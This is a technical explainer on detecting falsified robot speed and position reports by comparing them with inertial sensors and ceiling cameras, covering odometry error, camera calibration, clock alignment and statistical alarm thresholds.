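# Checking Robot Speed and Position Reports Against Independent Observation

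## Robot reports and the safety decisions that depend on them

A mobile robot continually measures its own speed and position and sends the values to other machines, such as a fleet computer that assigns routes or a device that can cut power to the motors. Each value is a report, and a stream of reports is also called telemetry. Robot arms send reports too, mostly of joint angles. Some receivers use these reports for safety. The safety layer is the part of the system that can slow or stop the robot, and it is separate from the part that plans the robot's tasks. If the robot is moving fast but its reports show a low speed, the safety layer does not intervene.

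A safety layer can check a robot's reports by comparing them with a second source that measures or predicts the same motion. The difference between the two values is called the residual. Every sensor has some error, so the residual is rarely zero, and the designer has to choose a threshold, the size of residual that triggers an alarm. The detection delay is the time from the start of a falsification to the first alarm. The second source may be on the robot itself, such as an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation rate. It may also be an outside observation, which comes from equipment that the robot's controller cannot alter, such as a ceiling camera. In either case, the two sources must be independent, meaning that no single fault or intrusion can alter both.

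### The example vehicle

An imaginary warehouse vehicle carries bins between shelves. It has an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and a rotation sensor on each of its two driven wheels. A ceiling camera covers the aisle. Near people, the vehicle may drive no faster than 0.3 metres per second (m/s), well below walking pace.

If someone altered the software that sends the vehicle's reports, the vehicle could exceed the speed limit while reporting a speed below it. In a large falsification, it might report 0.25 m/s while driving at 1.0 m/s. In a small one, it might report 0.28 m/s while driving at 0.40 m/s.

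| | Reported speed | Real speed | Difference | Unreported travel in 10 s | Kinetic energy, against that at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large falsification | 0.25 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 7.5 m | 11 times |
| Small falsification | 0.28 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.8 times |

The table includes the last column because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives wheeled robots a typical mass of 10 to 500 kg and a top speed of 1 to 5 m/s, so the example robot is slow even at 1.0 m/s. If it weighed 100 kg, it would carry 4.5 joules at the speed limit and 50 joules at 1.0 m/s. The smaller falsification involves less kinetic energy but is harder to detect, because 0.12 m/s is much closer to ordinary sensor error.

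The column for unreported travel also matters because anyone who falsifies the speed must falsify the position too, by an amount that grows every second. Otherwise, the two reports will soon contradict each other.

### From the wheel to the safety layer

A robot's speed measurement starts as a count of pulses from an encoder, a rotation sensor on the wheel or motor shaft that gives a fixed number of pulses per turn. Firmware, the small program built into the motor electronics, counts the pulses over a short interval. If a wheel has a circumference of 0.5 m and its encoder gives 1,000 pulses per turn, each pulse represents 0.5 mm of travel. Forty pulses in 20 milliseconds therefore represent 20 mm of travel, or a speed of 1.0 m/s. Adding up the travel gives a position. Speed and position computed from wheel rotation are called wheel odometry.

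The reported speed can already be wrong at this point. A wheel can spin on a wet floor without moving the vehicle, and a worn encoder can drop pulses. The firmware can also store the wrong wheel circumference. If it holds 0.125 m instead of 0.5 m, the same forty pulses give a plausible but false speed of 0.25 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

The controller software then takes the wheel speeds and usually combines them with other measurements into one estimate. This is called sensor fusion, and it usually gives more weight to the measurements that the designer expects to be accurate. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and repairing robot software, simulates a two-wheeled robot of roughly this kind, with wheel encoders, a compass, an intermittent position fix and a noisy gyro (a sensor for turn rate). Both of its control programs fuse wheel motion with the gyro. Fusion smooths out small errors,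 but it does not by itself reveal that one input is false. It may produce an estimate between the false value and the true one.

The controller steers with the fused estimate and sends out a copy of it as the report. Software writes the report, and no physical law forces it to match the estimate used for steering, so a changed program can report any value.

The format of the network message that carries the report depends on the installation. One current format is VDA 5050, which the German automotive and machinery industry associations developed for fleets of mixed makes. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), each robot sends its state to a broker, a server that forwards messages to subscribers, including the fleet computer. A robot that can determine its position must include it, and can also include its velocity. The robot sends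 this message when certain events occur and at least every 30 seconds. These events include starting and stopping, but not a mere change of speed. The format also allows for lost messages. *RoboDx* simulates a link that delays, reorders and drops messages. A correct report can therefore be out of date when a receiver uses it, because a vehicle moving at 1.0 m/s covers 30 m in the 30 seconds that can pass between messages. An intruder on an unprotected network could also change the message in transit.

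VDA states that its document is not a safety standard, does not specify cybersecurity measures, and leaves the security of the protocol to whoever configures the broker. Anyone who builds a safety function on these messages has to supply the missing protection.

### What the safety layer decides with the value

The most direct use of a robot's speed reports is to enforce the speed limit near people. When a scanner or camera detects a person nearby, the safety layer brakes the vehicle only if its reported speed is above 0.3 m/s.

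Enforcing zone speed limits also requires the robot's position. Under VDA 5050, the fleet computer can set maximum speeds for areas of the floor, and the lowest limit applies where these areas overlap. A false position can put the vehicle under the wrong limit even if its speed is right. The format also has zones that a robot may enter only with permission. The robot requests access, keeps the granted request in its state message to show that it is still inside, and removes it after leaving. If the robot removed the request too early, the fleet computer could let a second vehicle into an occupied area. Tracking progress along a route likewise relies on the robot's own report, since the robot determines when it has passed a waypoint.

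Separation distance is the gap that must remain between robot and person so that the robot can stop in time. Safety standards specify how to calculate it. It depends on speed because the robot keeps moving while the system reacts and then needs room to brake. With a reaction time of half a second, a vehicle at 0.25 m/s travels 12.5 cm before braking starts, and a vehicle at 1.0 m/s travels 50 cm. At the same deceleration, the faster vehicle's braking distance is sixteen times as long. A safety layer that calculates the gap from a falsely low reported speed will therefore let a person come much too close. Even in the small falsification, the braking distance is about twice what the report implies.

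### Faults, deceived sensors and altered controllers

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that unsafe motion can arise without any malicious compromise. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a run in which the robot's odometry jumped after sixteen seconds. The new position was wrong, so the goal appeared to be somewhere else, and the controller demanded full speed in a direction that led to a wall. A safety filter between the controller and the motors prevented the collision. The odometry error did not affect the filter because it took its distances directly from a lidar, a laser scanner on the robot. The robot slid along parallel to the wall, passed through a doorway and continued towards the false goal. The filter did not correct the position error, so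 a rule that depended on position, such as a zone limit, would still have used the wrong position.

To the controller, a deceived sensor looks much like a faulty one, but somebody has caused the error, either with a false physical signal or by corrupting the sensor's data before the controller receives them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 500 papers, lists spoofing (false signals), jamming and data corruption as attacks on sensors, with navigation failure among the consequences. The controller then calculates correctly from a wrong input and acts on the result. Suppose the wheel reading has dropped to a quarter of the true speed and the controller is trying to hold 0.25 m/s. It will raise the motor power until the reading is 0.25 m/s, when the vehicle is actually moving at 1.0 m/s. An engineer who examined the controller's internal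 records would also find 0.25 m/s.

When a robot's controller has been altered, the correct speed exists inside the machine, but the robot reports a different one. *From bits to atoms* treats firmware and controller compromise separately from attacks that enter through the sensors, and notes that a robot compromised in this way can follow an abnormal path while its high-level logic appears normal. The example vehicle's two falsifications belong in the firmware and controller category.

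| | Real speed | Speed in the controller | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Wheel sensor faulty or deceived | 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Controller altered | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The last column is the same in every row, so the report alone is not enough to distinguish the cases. A report is falsified in the strict sense if it differs from the real motion because someone or something altered it. Only the deceived sensor and the altered controller produce such a report. A slipping wheel produces an ordinary measurement error.

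The choice of a second source depends on whether the wheel sensor or the controller is at fault. If only the wheel sensor is wrong, the IMU on the same vehicle may well expose it. An altered controller usually handles the IMU data too and can change them to match, so the ceiling camera is then the remaining check. The simulation in *RoboDx* provides an ideal version of that check by recording the robot's true position and heading where the robot's software cannot write to them. Real buildings have no such record, so an outside observation only approximates it.

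### Why range limits and encryption do not catch it

The simplest test of a report is a range limit. If the vehicle cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, a reported 9 m/s is clearly wrong, and so is a jump from zero to full speed within a few milliseconds. These tests take almost no effort to run, and they catch broken cables and garbled messages. They cannot catch a false report of 0.25 m/s, because a working vehicle would report that speed near people. Tightening the range does not help, because it must still include 0.25 m/s.

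Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message. Authentication, which normally goes with it, lets the receiver verify that the message came from the holder of a certain secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. Both protect the message as it crosses the network, but neither shows that the reported number is correct. The controller holds the key, so if its software writes 0.25 in place of 1.0 and then signs the message, the signature is valid and the receiver accepts it. If a sensor is deceived, the number is wrong before the message is encrypted or signed. Sabouri points out that in remotely operated robots, authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to adjacent layers.

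Timestamps and message counters have the same limit. They let the receiver reject an old message that someone resends, but a compromised controller can still put an old speed value into a new message with a correct timestamp.

### Cases from 2010 to 2026

The best-known falsification of this kind was by Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges, not robots, at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that the program recorded normal sensor readings and presented them again during the attack, a technique called replay. The operators' screens suggested normal operation, and the automatic alarm routines received the same recorded values. Because the operators and the alarm software relied on the same source, the second check added nothing against this attack.

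The standard reference for robots is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017), a laboratory study of a widely used industrial arm. Inside the arm's controller, one computer read the joint positions and drove the motors, a main computer planned the movements, and a hand-held display gave the operator information. These parts accepted one another's messages without further checks. The researchers showed that an intruder could make the display read "motors off" and "manual" while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. A person who relied on the display might walk up to a machine that could start at any moment. TrendAI's *Rogue Robots* describes this class of attack in general terms and gives operator injury as its effect.

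The researchers falsified the robot's reported condition, not its speed, so the study is better evidence about the reporting path than about the exact speed value. Their arm also had a separate safety board, made mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users could not reprogram. Some newer arms, built to work beside people without a fence, switched between manual and automatic mode in software alone. A follow-up, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, traces the weakness to older designs that treat components and networks as trusted, in equipment that factories cannot quickly replace. More than half of the 20 specialists who answered a questionnaire from Quarta and colleagues did not consider a cyber attack a realistic threat, though the sample is small and nine years old.

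Robot controllers still have serious security flaws. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), a security notice from a Danish maker of robot arms, describes a flaw in its controller software rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could take over the controller without a password if a certain network service was switched on and reachable. The company fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and stated that these robots are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), a notice published in May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the affected product as deployed worldwide in critical manufacturing. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw at the time.

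Neither notice mentions false speed values. But that computer composes the robot's reports, so an intruder who controls it could falsify them, and they would still come from a valid sender.

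## How wheels, inertial sensors and overhead cameras measure motion

The example warehouse vehicle has one driven wheel on each side and steers by turning them at different speeds. Engineers call this arrangement a differential drive. Let v_L and v_R be the speeds at which the left and right wheels roll along the floor, and L the distance between the wheels. The vehicle's speed v and its turning rate are then

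v = (v_R + v_L) / 2

turning rate = (v_R − v_L) / L

If a vehicle's wheels are 0.5 m apart and roll at 0.9 m/s on the left and 1.1 m/s on the right, the vehicle moves at 1.0 m/s and turns left at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second.

The controller calculates the robot's position from its speed and turning rate in small steps. In each interval of, say, 20 milliseconds, it adds the turning rate times the interval to the heading. It then moves the position by the speed times the interval in the direction of the new heading. Each position is calculated from the one before, so an error in any step remains in all later positions.

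### Wrong wheel sizes and slip

The controller calculates the left and right wheel speeds, v_L and v_R, from the encoder pulses and a stored wheel radius. In *A Generalized Framework for Autonomous Calibration of Wheeled Mobile Robots*, Nutalapati, Arora and colleagues (2020) calibrate a separate radius for each wheel, along with the wheel spacing. They advise repeating the calibration regularly because robots wear with use.

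If both stored radii are 2% too large, the computed speed is 2% too high. At 1.0 m/s, that error is 0.02 m/s, much less than the 0.12 m/s gap in the small falsification. A mismatch between the wheels causes a larger position error. If the right wheel has worn down by 1% but the controller still stores equal radii, the right wheel rolls at 0.99 m/s when both encoders indicate 1.0 m/s. The vehicle turns right at 0.02 radians per second while the odometry shows a straight line. After 10 seconds, the heading is about 11 degrees off and the vehicle is about 1 m to the side of its computed position, although the speed error is only 0.5%.

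The equations also assume that the wheels roll without slipping. A wheel that spins without gripping makes the computed speed too high, and a wheel that locks and slides during braking makes it too low, because the encoder reads zero while the vehicle is still moving. Nothing in the encoder signal distinguishes these cases from normal rolling.

Mandve and Kant (2026), in *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots*, measured how far wheel odometry differs from actual motion in hard manoeuvres. Their small two-wheeled robot approached a virtual obstacle on a tiled floor at 45, 55 or 65 cm/s, then either braked or turned in one of four ways. An overhead camera provided the reference measurements in 539 usable trials. When the robot spun with its wheels driven in opposite directions, the average difference between encoder heading and camera heading rose from 3.8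 degrees at the lowest speed to 8.9 degrees at the highest. In a wide turn with both wheels driven forwards, it stayed near 6.2 degrees at all three speeds. An incorrect value for the wheel spacing would contribute to these differences, but a fixed calibration error of this kind does not easily explain growth with speed. Mandve and Kant do not claim to have shown that wheel slip is the cause, and they tested only one robot on one surface.

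### Inertial sensors

An IMU does not depend on contact with the floor, so wheel slip does not affect it directly. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, so their forward reading is zero whether a vehicle is moving at a steady 0.25 m/s or a steady 1.0 m/s. To calculate speed, the controller has to start from a known speed, usually standstill, and add up all the acceleration since then. It then has to add up those speeds to get position.

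Both sums also collect the sensor's error. If the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount b, the speed error after t seconds is bt and the position error is bt²/2. With b = 0.05 m/s², the errors grow as follows:

| Time since the last known speed | Speed error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 cm |
| 2 s | 0.10 m/s | 10 cm |
| 5 s | 0.25 m/s | 62.5 cm |
| 10 s | 0.50 m/s | 2.5 m |

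Even a good sensor can produce an error of this size. If the floor or the sensor tilts by 0.3 degrees and the controller does not correct for it, gravity adds about 0.05 m/s² to the forward reading. After 2.4 seconds, the speed error is as large as the 0.12 m/s that the small falsification hides. The controller can reset its speed estimate to zero whenever the vehicle stops, if something other than the IMU confirms the stop.

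The controller has to sum the gyro's turning rate over time only once to get the heading, so a constant error of 0.1 degrees per second grows to 1 degree after 10 seconds and 6 degrees after a minute. In the spins that Mandve and Kant tested, the gyro heading differed from the camera heading by about 3 degrees at every speed, while the difference between the encoder and camera headings more than doubled. They had corrected the gyro for its constant error, and each recording was short.

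Errors accumulate in both wheel and IMU tracking because neither sensor measures the robot's position in the building. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes them as suitable for tracking motion over short durations and calls for additional sensing to determine the robot's position. The researchers used ceiling cameras in a Volvo truck factory, where six robots carried mufflers to the assembly line through an area shared with pedestrians and manually driven vehicles.

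### From a camera image to a position on the floor

A camera image gives the robot's position in pixels, and an installer has to calibrate the camera before the system can convert them to metres. Wide-angle lenses bend straight lines, especially near the edge of the image, so the installer photographs a checkerboard in many positions and software computes the lens correction from the known pattern. *A hybrid pipeline for dynamic ontology-based semantic mapping* (2026) describes this procedure for a camera that tracks a small humanoid robot. The correction comes first because the next step works only if straight lines on the floor are straight in the image.

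That step is the homography, a formula that assigns a floor position to each pixel. For a pixel with column p and row q, it gives the floor coordinates

x = (k1·p + k2·q + k3) / (k7·p + k8·q + 1)

y = (k4·p + k5·q + k6) / (k7·p + k8·q + 1)

The division accounts for perspective, since a metre of floor takes up fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. The eight constants k1 to k8 depend on where the camera hangs and how it points. Each floor point with a known position gives two equations, one for x and one for y, so four points are enough to find the constants, and extra points allow a check. *Robot Soccer Kit* (2025), which describes a small tracked playing field for education, uses 16 known points and compares the computed position of each with its real one. If someone bumps the camera, repeating this comparison will show it.

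The system then has to find the robot in the image. The simplest method is to fix a printed square marker to the top of the robot. ArUco and AprilTag markers, two common types, carry a black-and-white pattern that encodes a number. Software locates the four corners, averages them to get the centre, and computes the heading from their arrangement. In the Volvo factory, each robot carries a 10 cm ArUco marker, and fifteen cameras at a height of about 8 m cover the whole driving area.

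If a robot has no marker, software has to recognise it by its shape. In *External Camera-based Mobile Robot Pose Estimation for Collaborative Perception*, Bultmann, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2023) trained neural networks to find a robot in the image and then locate fixed points on its base. A central computer searched for the floor position and heading at which a 3D model of the robot best matched the points from all cameras. A simpler system takes the lower edge of the robot's outline as the place where it touches the floor, but a shelf or a pallet can hide that edge.

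### The error from the robot's height

The homography is correct only for points on the floor. A marker on top of a robot is above the floor, so the line from the camera through the marker meets the floor beyond the robot. The computed position is therefore too far from the point directly below the camera.

Similar triangles give the size of the error. If the camera hangs at height H and the marker is at height h, the homography multiplies the marker's distance from the point below the camera by H/(H − h). For a camera at 8 m and a marker at 0.5 m, the factor is 8/7.5, or 1.067, so a vehicle 3 m from that point appears to be 3.2 m away, an error of 20 cm. Its measured speed is also 6.7% too high, so 0.30 m/s becomes 0.32 m/s. For the same marker height, a lower camera makes the error larger. Mandve and Kant had a camera 77 cm above the floor and a marker at 8 cm, which stretches distances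 by about 12%.

The correction multiplies the computed distance by (H − h)/H. It requires the marker's height, which an installer can measure once for each type of robot. The height of a point on the robot's outline is harder to establish because it depends on which part of it the software has picked out.

### Matching a track to the right robot

The safety layer must compare each robot's report with the camera track of the same robot. If two robots pass each other and the tracking software swaps their identities, the safety layer can end up comparing the report of a robot standing at a shelf with the track of one driving at 1.0 m/s. An accurate report then produces a large residual, and a false one may happen to match the wrong track.

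Numbered markers largely solve the problem of keeping track of which robot is which, since every image with a readable marker identifies the robot again. Lights can serve the same purpose. *ODG-NoMaD* (2026) mentions earlier work in which LEDs let an overhead camera locate and identify small robots at the same time. If the system instead assigns each report to the nearest camera track, the report helps select the evidence used to check it, and a robot with a falsified position could be matched to another robot's track.

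Without markers, the software has to keep track of which object is which from one image to the next and across cameras. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large benchmark for this task with people, forklifts and several kinds of robot, mostly in simulated warehouses. It rates systems by HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which combines scores for detecting objects in the right place and for keeping their identities, with a maximum of 100. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 69.9 and used depth images as well as colour. The best entry that worked without later images, as a safety layer must, scored 67.3.

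The 2026 competition added hidden footage from two real warehouses, without depth images. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (Shrestha, Nakayama and Scott, 2026) reports that the best score on the public leaderboard in mid-August was 56.5. The paper's system came third with 38.0. Its score for placing detected objects was within about a point of the second-placed system's, but its score for keeping identities was 31.1 against 56.5. Scores from different years are not directly comparable because the test material changed, and HOTA scores cannot be converted into centimetres.

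Shrestha and colleagues reduced identity errors partly with a distance limit. Their software does not continue a track if the object would have to have moved more than 2.5 m, plus 0.15 m for each image since the last sighting. This prevents confusion between objects at opposite ends of a hall, but not between two vehicles passing in an aisle, which are well within 2.5 m of each other. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) lists changing light, motion blur, blocked views and slight errors in calibration or timing among the effects in real footage that can degrade both floor positions and identities. A warehouse operator who can put a marker on every robot therefore has little reason to rely on appearance alone.

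### Speed from two positions

A camera gives positions, so the system has to calculate the speed. It takes two position fixes T seconds apart and divides the distance between them by T. Each fix has a random error with standard deviation σ, the typical size of the error along the direction of travel. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. The variance of the distance is then 2σ² and its standard deviation is √2·σ. Dividing by T gives the standard deviation of the speed:

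speed error = √2·σ / T

With σ = 2 cm, the results are:

| Time between fixes | Speed error | Distance travelled at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.28 m/s | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.057 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 0.028 m/s | 1.0 m |

At T = 0.1 s, the error is more than twice the 0.12 m/s hidden by the small falsification. At T = 1 s, the error is less than a quarter of that 0.12 m/s, but the vehicle travels a metre during the measurement. The result is also an average over that second, so it understates the current speed of an accelerating vehicle. T therefore affects both the alarm threshold and the detection delay.

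Software can reduce the error over the same interval by using every image instead of only the first and last. A camera with 30 images per second delivers 31 fixes in one second, counting both ends. Fitting a straight line through them reduces the speed error from 0.028 m/s to 0.012 m/s if the errors are independent from image to image. Often they aren't independent, because a reflection or a partly covered marker can shift several fixes in the same direction.

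A constant position error does not affect the speed, since it cancels when the software subtracts one fix from the other. *Investigation of ArUco Marker Placement for Planar Indoor Localization* (2025) reports a systematic error of this kind, caused by imperfect calibration and possibly by installation errors, that additional markers did not remove. It would shift a position comparison but largely cancel in a speed comparison over a short distance. An error that changes across the floor does not cancel, and neither does the stretching from an uncorrected marker height.

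The image rate limits how short T can be. In the Volvo factory, the high-resolution images arrive once per second, because finding markers in them takes a lot of computing. If the longer side of each image spans the 12 m that a camera covers, a pixel represents about 3 mm of floor. The low-resolution images arrive ten times per second, but their pixels represent almost 2 cm each, and the system uses them only to find obstacles. Between camera fixes, each robot estimates its position from motor odometry. Brorsson and colleagues report that this combination gives accurate real-time positions for steering. An independent cross-check would need the camera fixes alone, because the combined position relies partly on the robot's own data.

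### Aligning the clocks

Two correct position measurements of a moving vehicle can disagree if they were taken at different times. The apparent disagreement is the vehicle's speed times the clock offset, so at 1.0 m/s, an offset of 50 milliseconds looks like a disagreement of 5 cm.

At a constant speed, the 5 cm gap stays the same, and it vanishes when the vehicle stops. If the reported position is calculated from a falsified speed, the gap keeps growing. When 0.12 m/s of speed is hidden, the gap reaches 5 cm after about 0.4 seconds. Speed comparisons are less sensitive to a clock offset, which affects them only while the speed is changing. If a vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², an offset of 50 milliseconds produces an apparent speed difference of 0.05 m/s. Irregular timing is more harmful. If two images are 0.1 seconds apart and one timestamp is wrong by 10 milliseconds, the computed speed is off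 by about 10%.

The timestamp should record when the camera took the image or the encoder made its count. If the receiver stamps the data on arrival, processing and transmission delays add to the offset. The devices also need a common time. Toro Diz, Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Measurement-Calibrated Multi-Camera Fusion for Vision-Based Indoor Localization*, synchronised three cameras with the Network Time Protocol, a standard method for setting computer clocks over a network. They treated detections within 0.08 s of each other as simultaneous, and a vehicle at 1.0 m/s would move 8 cm in that time. The cameras in the Volvo factory have no shared trigger, so their images show slightly different moments.

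If the recordings share no common clock, software can shift one in time until its pattern of motion best matches the other's. Mandve and Kant had to do this because the marker mount hid the light they had planned to use as a timing signal. The method worked in 456 of 540 recordings, and for the other 84 they lined up the moments when the robot began to move. It needs distinctive motion, such as a start or a turn, and works poorly on a vehicle that cruises in a straight line. It also assumes that the shape of the robot's own data is correct, so it would not detect an altered controller that delays every value by the same amount.

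Mandve and Kant's data also show that comparing different stretches of time can make sensors appear to disagree. The robot's software stored a gyro heading at the end of each commanded turn, but the robot continued to rotate a little afterwards. In one run, the stored value was 70.2 degrees, while the camera measured 88.7 degrees for the whole movement. When they added up the gyro readings over the whole movement, they got 89.3 degrees, so almost all of the disagreement had come from the choice of interval.

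### Accuracy in practice

An outside view can be much more accurate than a robot's own estimate of its position. *HeRoSwarm* (Starks, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes palm-sized robots that drive on a 2.5 by 1.75 m table under an overhead camera. The team tested the camera on markers placed at hand-measured points, and its positions were off by 0.8 cm on average. They then drove a robot along a set path and found that its wheel odometry differed from the camera's measurements by 6.3 cm on average and 12.8 cm at most. The robots' top speed was 28 cm/s, and a table has few of the obstructions and uneven patches of a warehouse floor.

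Bultmann and colleagues worked on a larger scale in 2023, in a cluttered room of about 240 m² with four cameras at a height of 2.5 m. Their reference was a commercial tracking system accurate to a few millimetres. The robot's internal position estimate was soon off by 20 to 30 cm, while the camera estimate stayed within 5 cm of the reference when at least two cameras had the robot in view. With only one camera, the unfiltered error averaged 13.8 cm, because it is hard to judge a narrow robot's distance from a single view. The internal estimate came from laser-scanner navigation, which is normally more accurate than wheel odometry alone, but clutter hid many of the walls it relied on. The averages come from waypoints where the robot stood still, so they provide little information about speed.

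More recent figures cover a wide range:

| Source | What the cameras tracked | Setup | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandve and Kant, 2026 | Stationary marker | One camera, 77 cm above the floor | 0.30 cm average offset |
| Toro Diz and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed floor points | Three cameras, area of 5.5 by 3 m | 2.5 to 6.1 cm, by camera and direction |
| Toro Diz and colleagues, 2026 | Walking person | The same three cameras combined | 13.9 cm |

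The large difference between the last two rows comes mainly from finding the person's feet in the image and from the movement itself. A rigid robot with a marker should be easier to locate, so 13.9 cm is probably too high for the example vehicle. But the figure is also optimistic in one respect, because Toro Diz and colleagues measured only how far the track strayed sideways from a known path. A track that ran half a metre ahead of or behind the person would have counted as having no error, although errors along the path are the ones that distort speed measurements.

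Mandve and Kant tested the marker at only two points, with nothing moving. Its measured position varied by only 0.014 cm from one image to the next, which would make the speed error negligible even at short intervals. On a moving vehicle, blur, timing and vibration add to the error.

These differences determine whether the check can detect the small falsification. If σ is 2 cm, two fixes one second apart give a speed error of 0.028 m/s. If σ were 13.9 cm along the direction of travel, the error would be 0.20 m/s, which would mask the hidden 0.12 m/s. An installer therefore has to measure σ in the building with a moving robot, for example by driving it past marked points at known times.

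## Measuring disagreement and setting the alarm threshold

To compare the example vehicle's reports with the ceiling camera, the safety layer calculates a residual at each test:

r = camera speed − reported speed

A positive residual means that the vehicle appears to be moving faster than it reports. The safety layer averages the reported speeds over the same window it uses for the camera speed. The threshold depends on how much an honest vehicle's residual normally differs from zero.

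### The expected spread of the residual

As with two position fixes, the variances add if the errors of the two speeds are statistically independent, meaning that one gives no hint of the other:

σ_r² = σ_report² + σ_camera²

Suppose the reported speed has an error of 0.02 m/s. With position fixes accurate to 2 cm, the camera speed has an error of 0.057 m/s over half a second and 0.028 m/s over a full second. The residual's standard deviation σ_r is then 0.060 m/s for the shorter window and 0.035 m/s for the longer one.

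| Window | σ_r | Large falsification (0.75 m/s) | Small falsification (0.12 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.060 m/s | 12.5 standard deviations | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 1 s | 0.035 m/s | 21.7 standard deviations | 3.5 standard deviations |

Most of the spread comes from the camera. With a perfect wheel sensor, σ_r over half a second would fall only from 0.060 to 0.057 m/s, so a better encoder would hardly help.

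Statistical independence differs from independence against faults and intrusions, though one cause can violate both. When a camera system combines its own measurements with the robot's odometry, as in the Volvo factory, part of any odometry error or falsification appears in both speeds and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

An installer can also measure the spread instead of calculating it. For *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues drove a wheeled Segway platform down a 16 m hallway 40 times and measured the spread of the recorded residuals. They left out the beginning of each run, before the robot had settled, so their figure describes steady driving in a straight line. In the spins that Mandve and Kant recorded, the gap between the wheel encoder and camera readings grew with speed. A threshold based on straight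 runs could therefore produce false alarms in turns.

### The Kalman filter and its prediction error

The safety layer can also compare a sensor reading with its predicted value. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of quantities such as speed, along with the estimate's uncertainty. It repeats three steps.

In the *predict* step, the filter calculates the speed the vehicle should have now from its last speed estimate and the latest motor command. The uncertainty grows because the load and the floor also affect the motion. For example, the prediction might be 0.30 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s.

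In the measurement step, a sensor with an error of 0.04 m/s reads 0.36 m/s, which differs from the prediction by 0.06 m/s. This prediction error is also a residual, and adding the variances as before gives it an expected spread of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 m/s. A difference of 0.06 m/s is therefore unremarkable.

In the correction step, the filter moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the reading. That fraction is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the reading's variances, here 0.0009/0.0025, or 0.36. The new estimate is about 0.32 m/s, and its standard deviation of 0.024 m/s is smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading.

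*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses this prediction error to look for falsified sensor values. In normal operation the error averages zero and has a known spread, and an attack should change the average or the spread.

When a reading is false, the correction step moves the filter's estimate part of the way toward it. Suppose the reading suddenly shifts by 0.12 m/s, the correction fraction stays at 0.36, and the prediction carries the last estimate forward. The shift contributes 0.12 m/s to the first residual, 0.077 m/s to the next and 0.049 m/s to the one after that. At ten readings a second, the estimate moves almost all the way to the false value within about a second. A model that predicts speed from the motor commands resists this better, provided the commands are genuine.

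With a ceiling camera, the safety layer can keep false reports out of its speed estimate by giving the filter only camera fixes. It then compares the estimate with the reported speed. The calculations below use a simpler estimate, the speed between two fixes, but the same tests work on either kind of residual.

### Testing one residual at a time

A residual of 0.12 m/s means one thing when σ_r is 0.060 m/s and another when it is 0.035 m/s. Dividing by σ_r removes this difference, and squaring removes the sign:

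z = (r / σ_r)²

If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), z follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which has an average of 1. Tables list the threshold that z will exceed with any chosen probability. For a probability of 0.005, the threshold is 7.88. The chi-square test raises an alarm whenever z is above this threshold, so honest reports trigger an alarm in one test out of 200.

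The test can also check several quantities together, such as speed along and across the aisle. A matrix then replaces σ_r² and accounts for errors that tend to occur together. The threshold rises with the number of quantities, reaching 10.6 for two at the same false-alarm rate.

For the example vehicle, the half-second window gives z = 156 for the large falsification, far above the threshold of 7.88. If the vehicle is already driving at 1.0 m/s when its reports drop to 0.25 m/s, the test can detect the falsification before false reports fill the window. After 0.2 seconds, they have shifted the average by 0.30 m/s, or five standard deviations.

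The small falsification gives z = 4.0, which is below the threshold of 7.88. It can still trigger an alarm, because random error adds to the hidden 0.12 m/s in some tests. The threshold corresponds to a residual of 2.81 standard deviations, or 0.168 m/s, so random error must add at least 0.048 m/s. This happens in about 21% of tests. With the one-second window, the alarm limit falls to 0.097 m/s, below the hidden speed, and the test detects the small falsification about 74% of the time.

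### Adding up small disagreements

The chi-square test treats each residual on its own. If z stays near 4 for a minute, the test has no memory of it, although honest reports would almost never produce such a run. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps that history in a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b)

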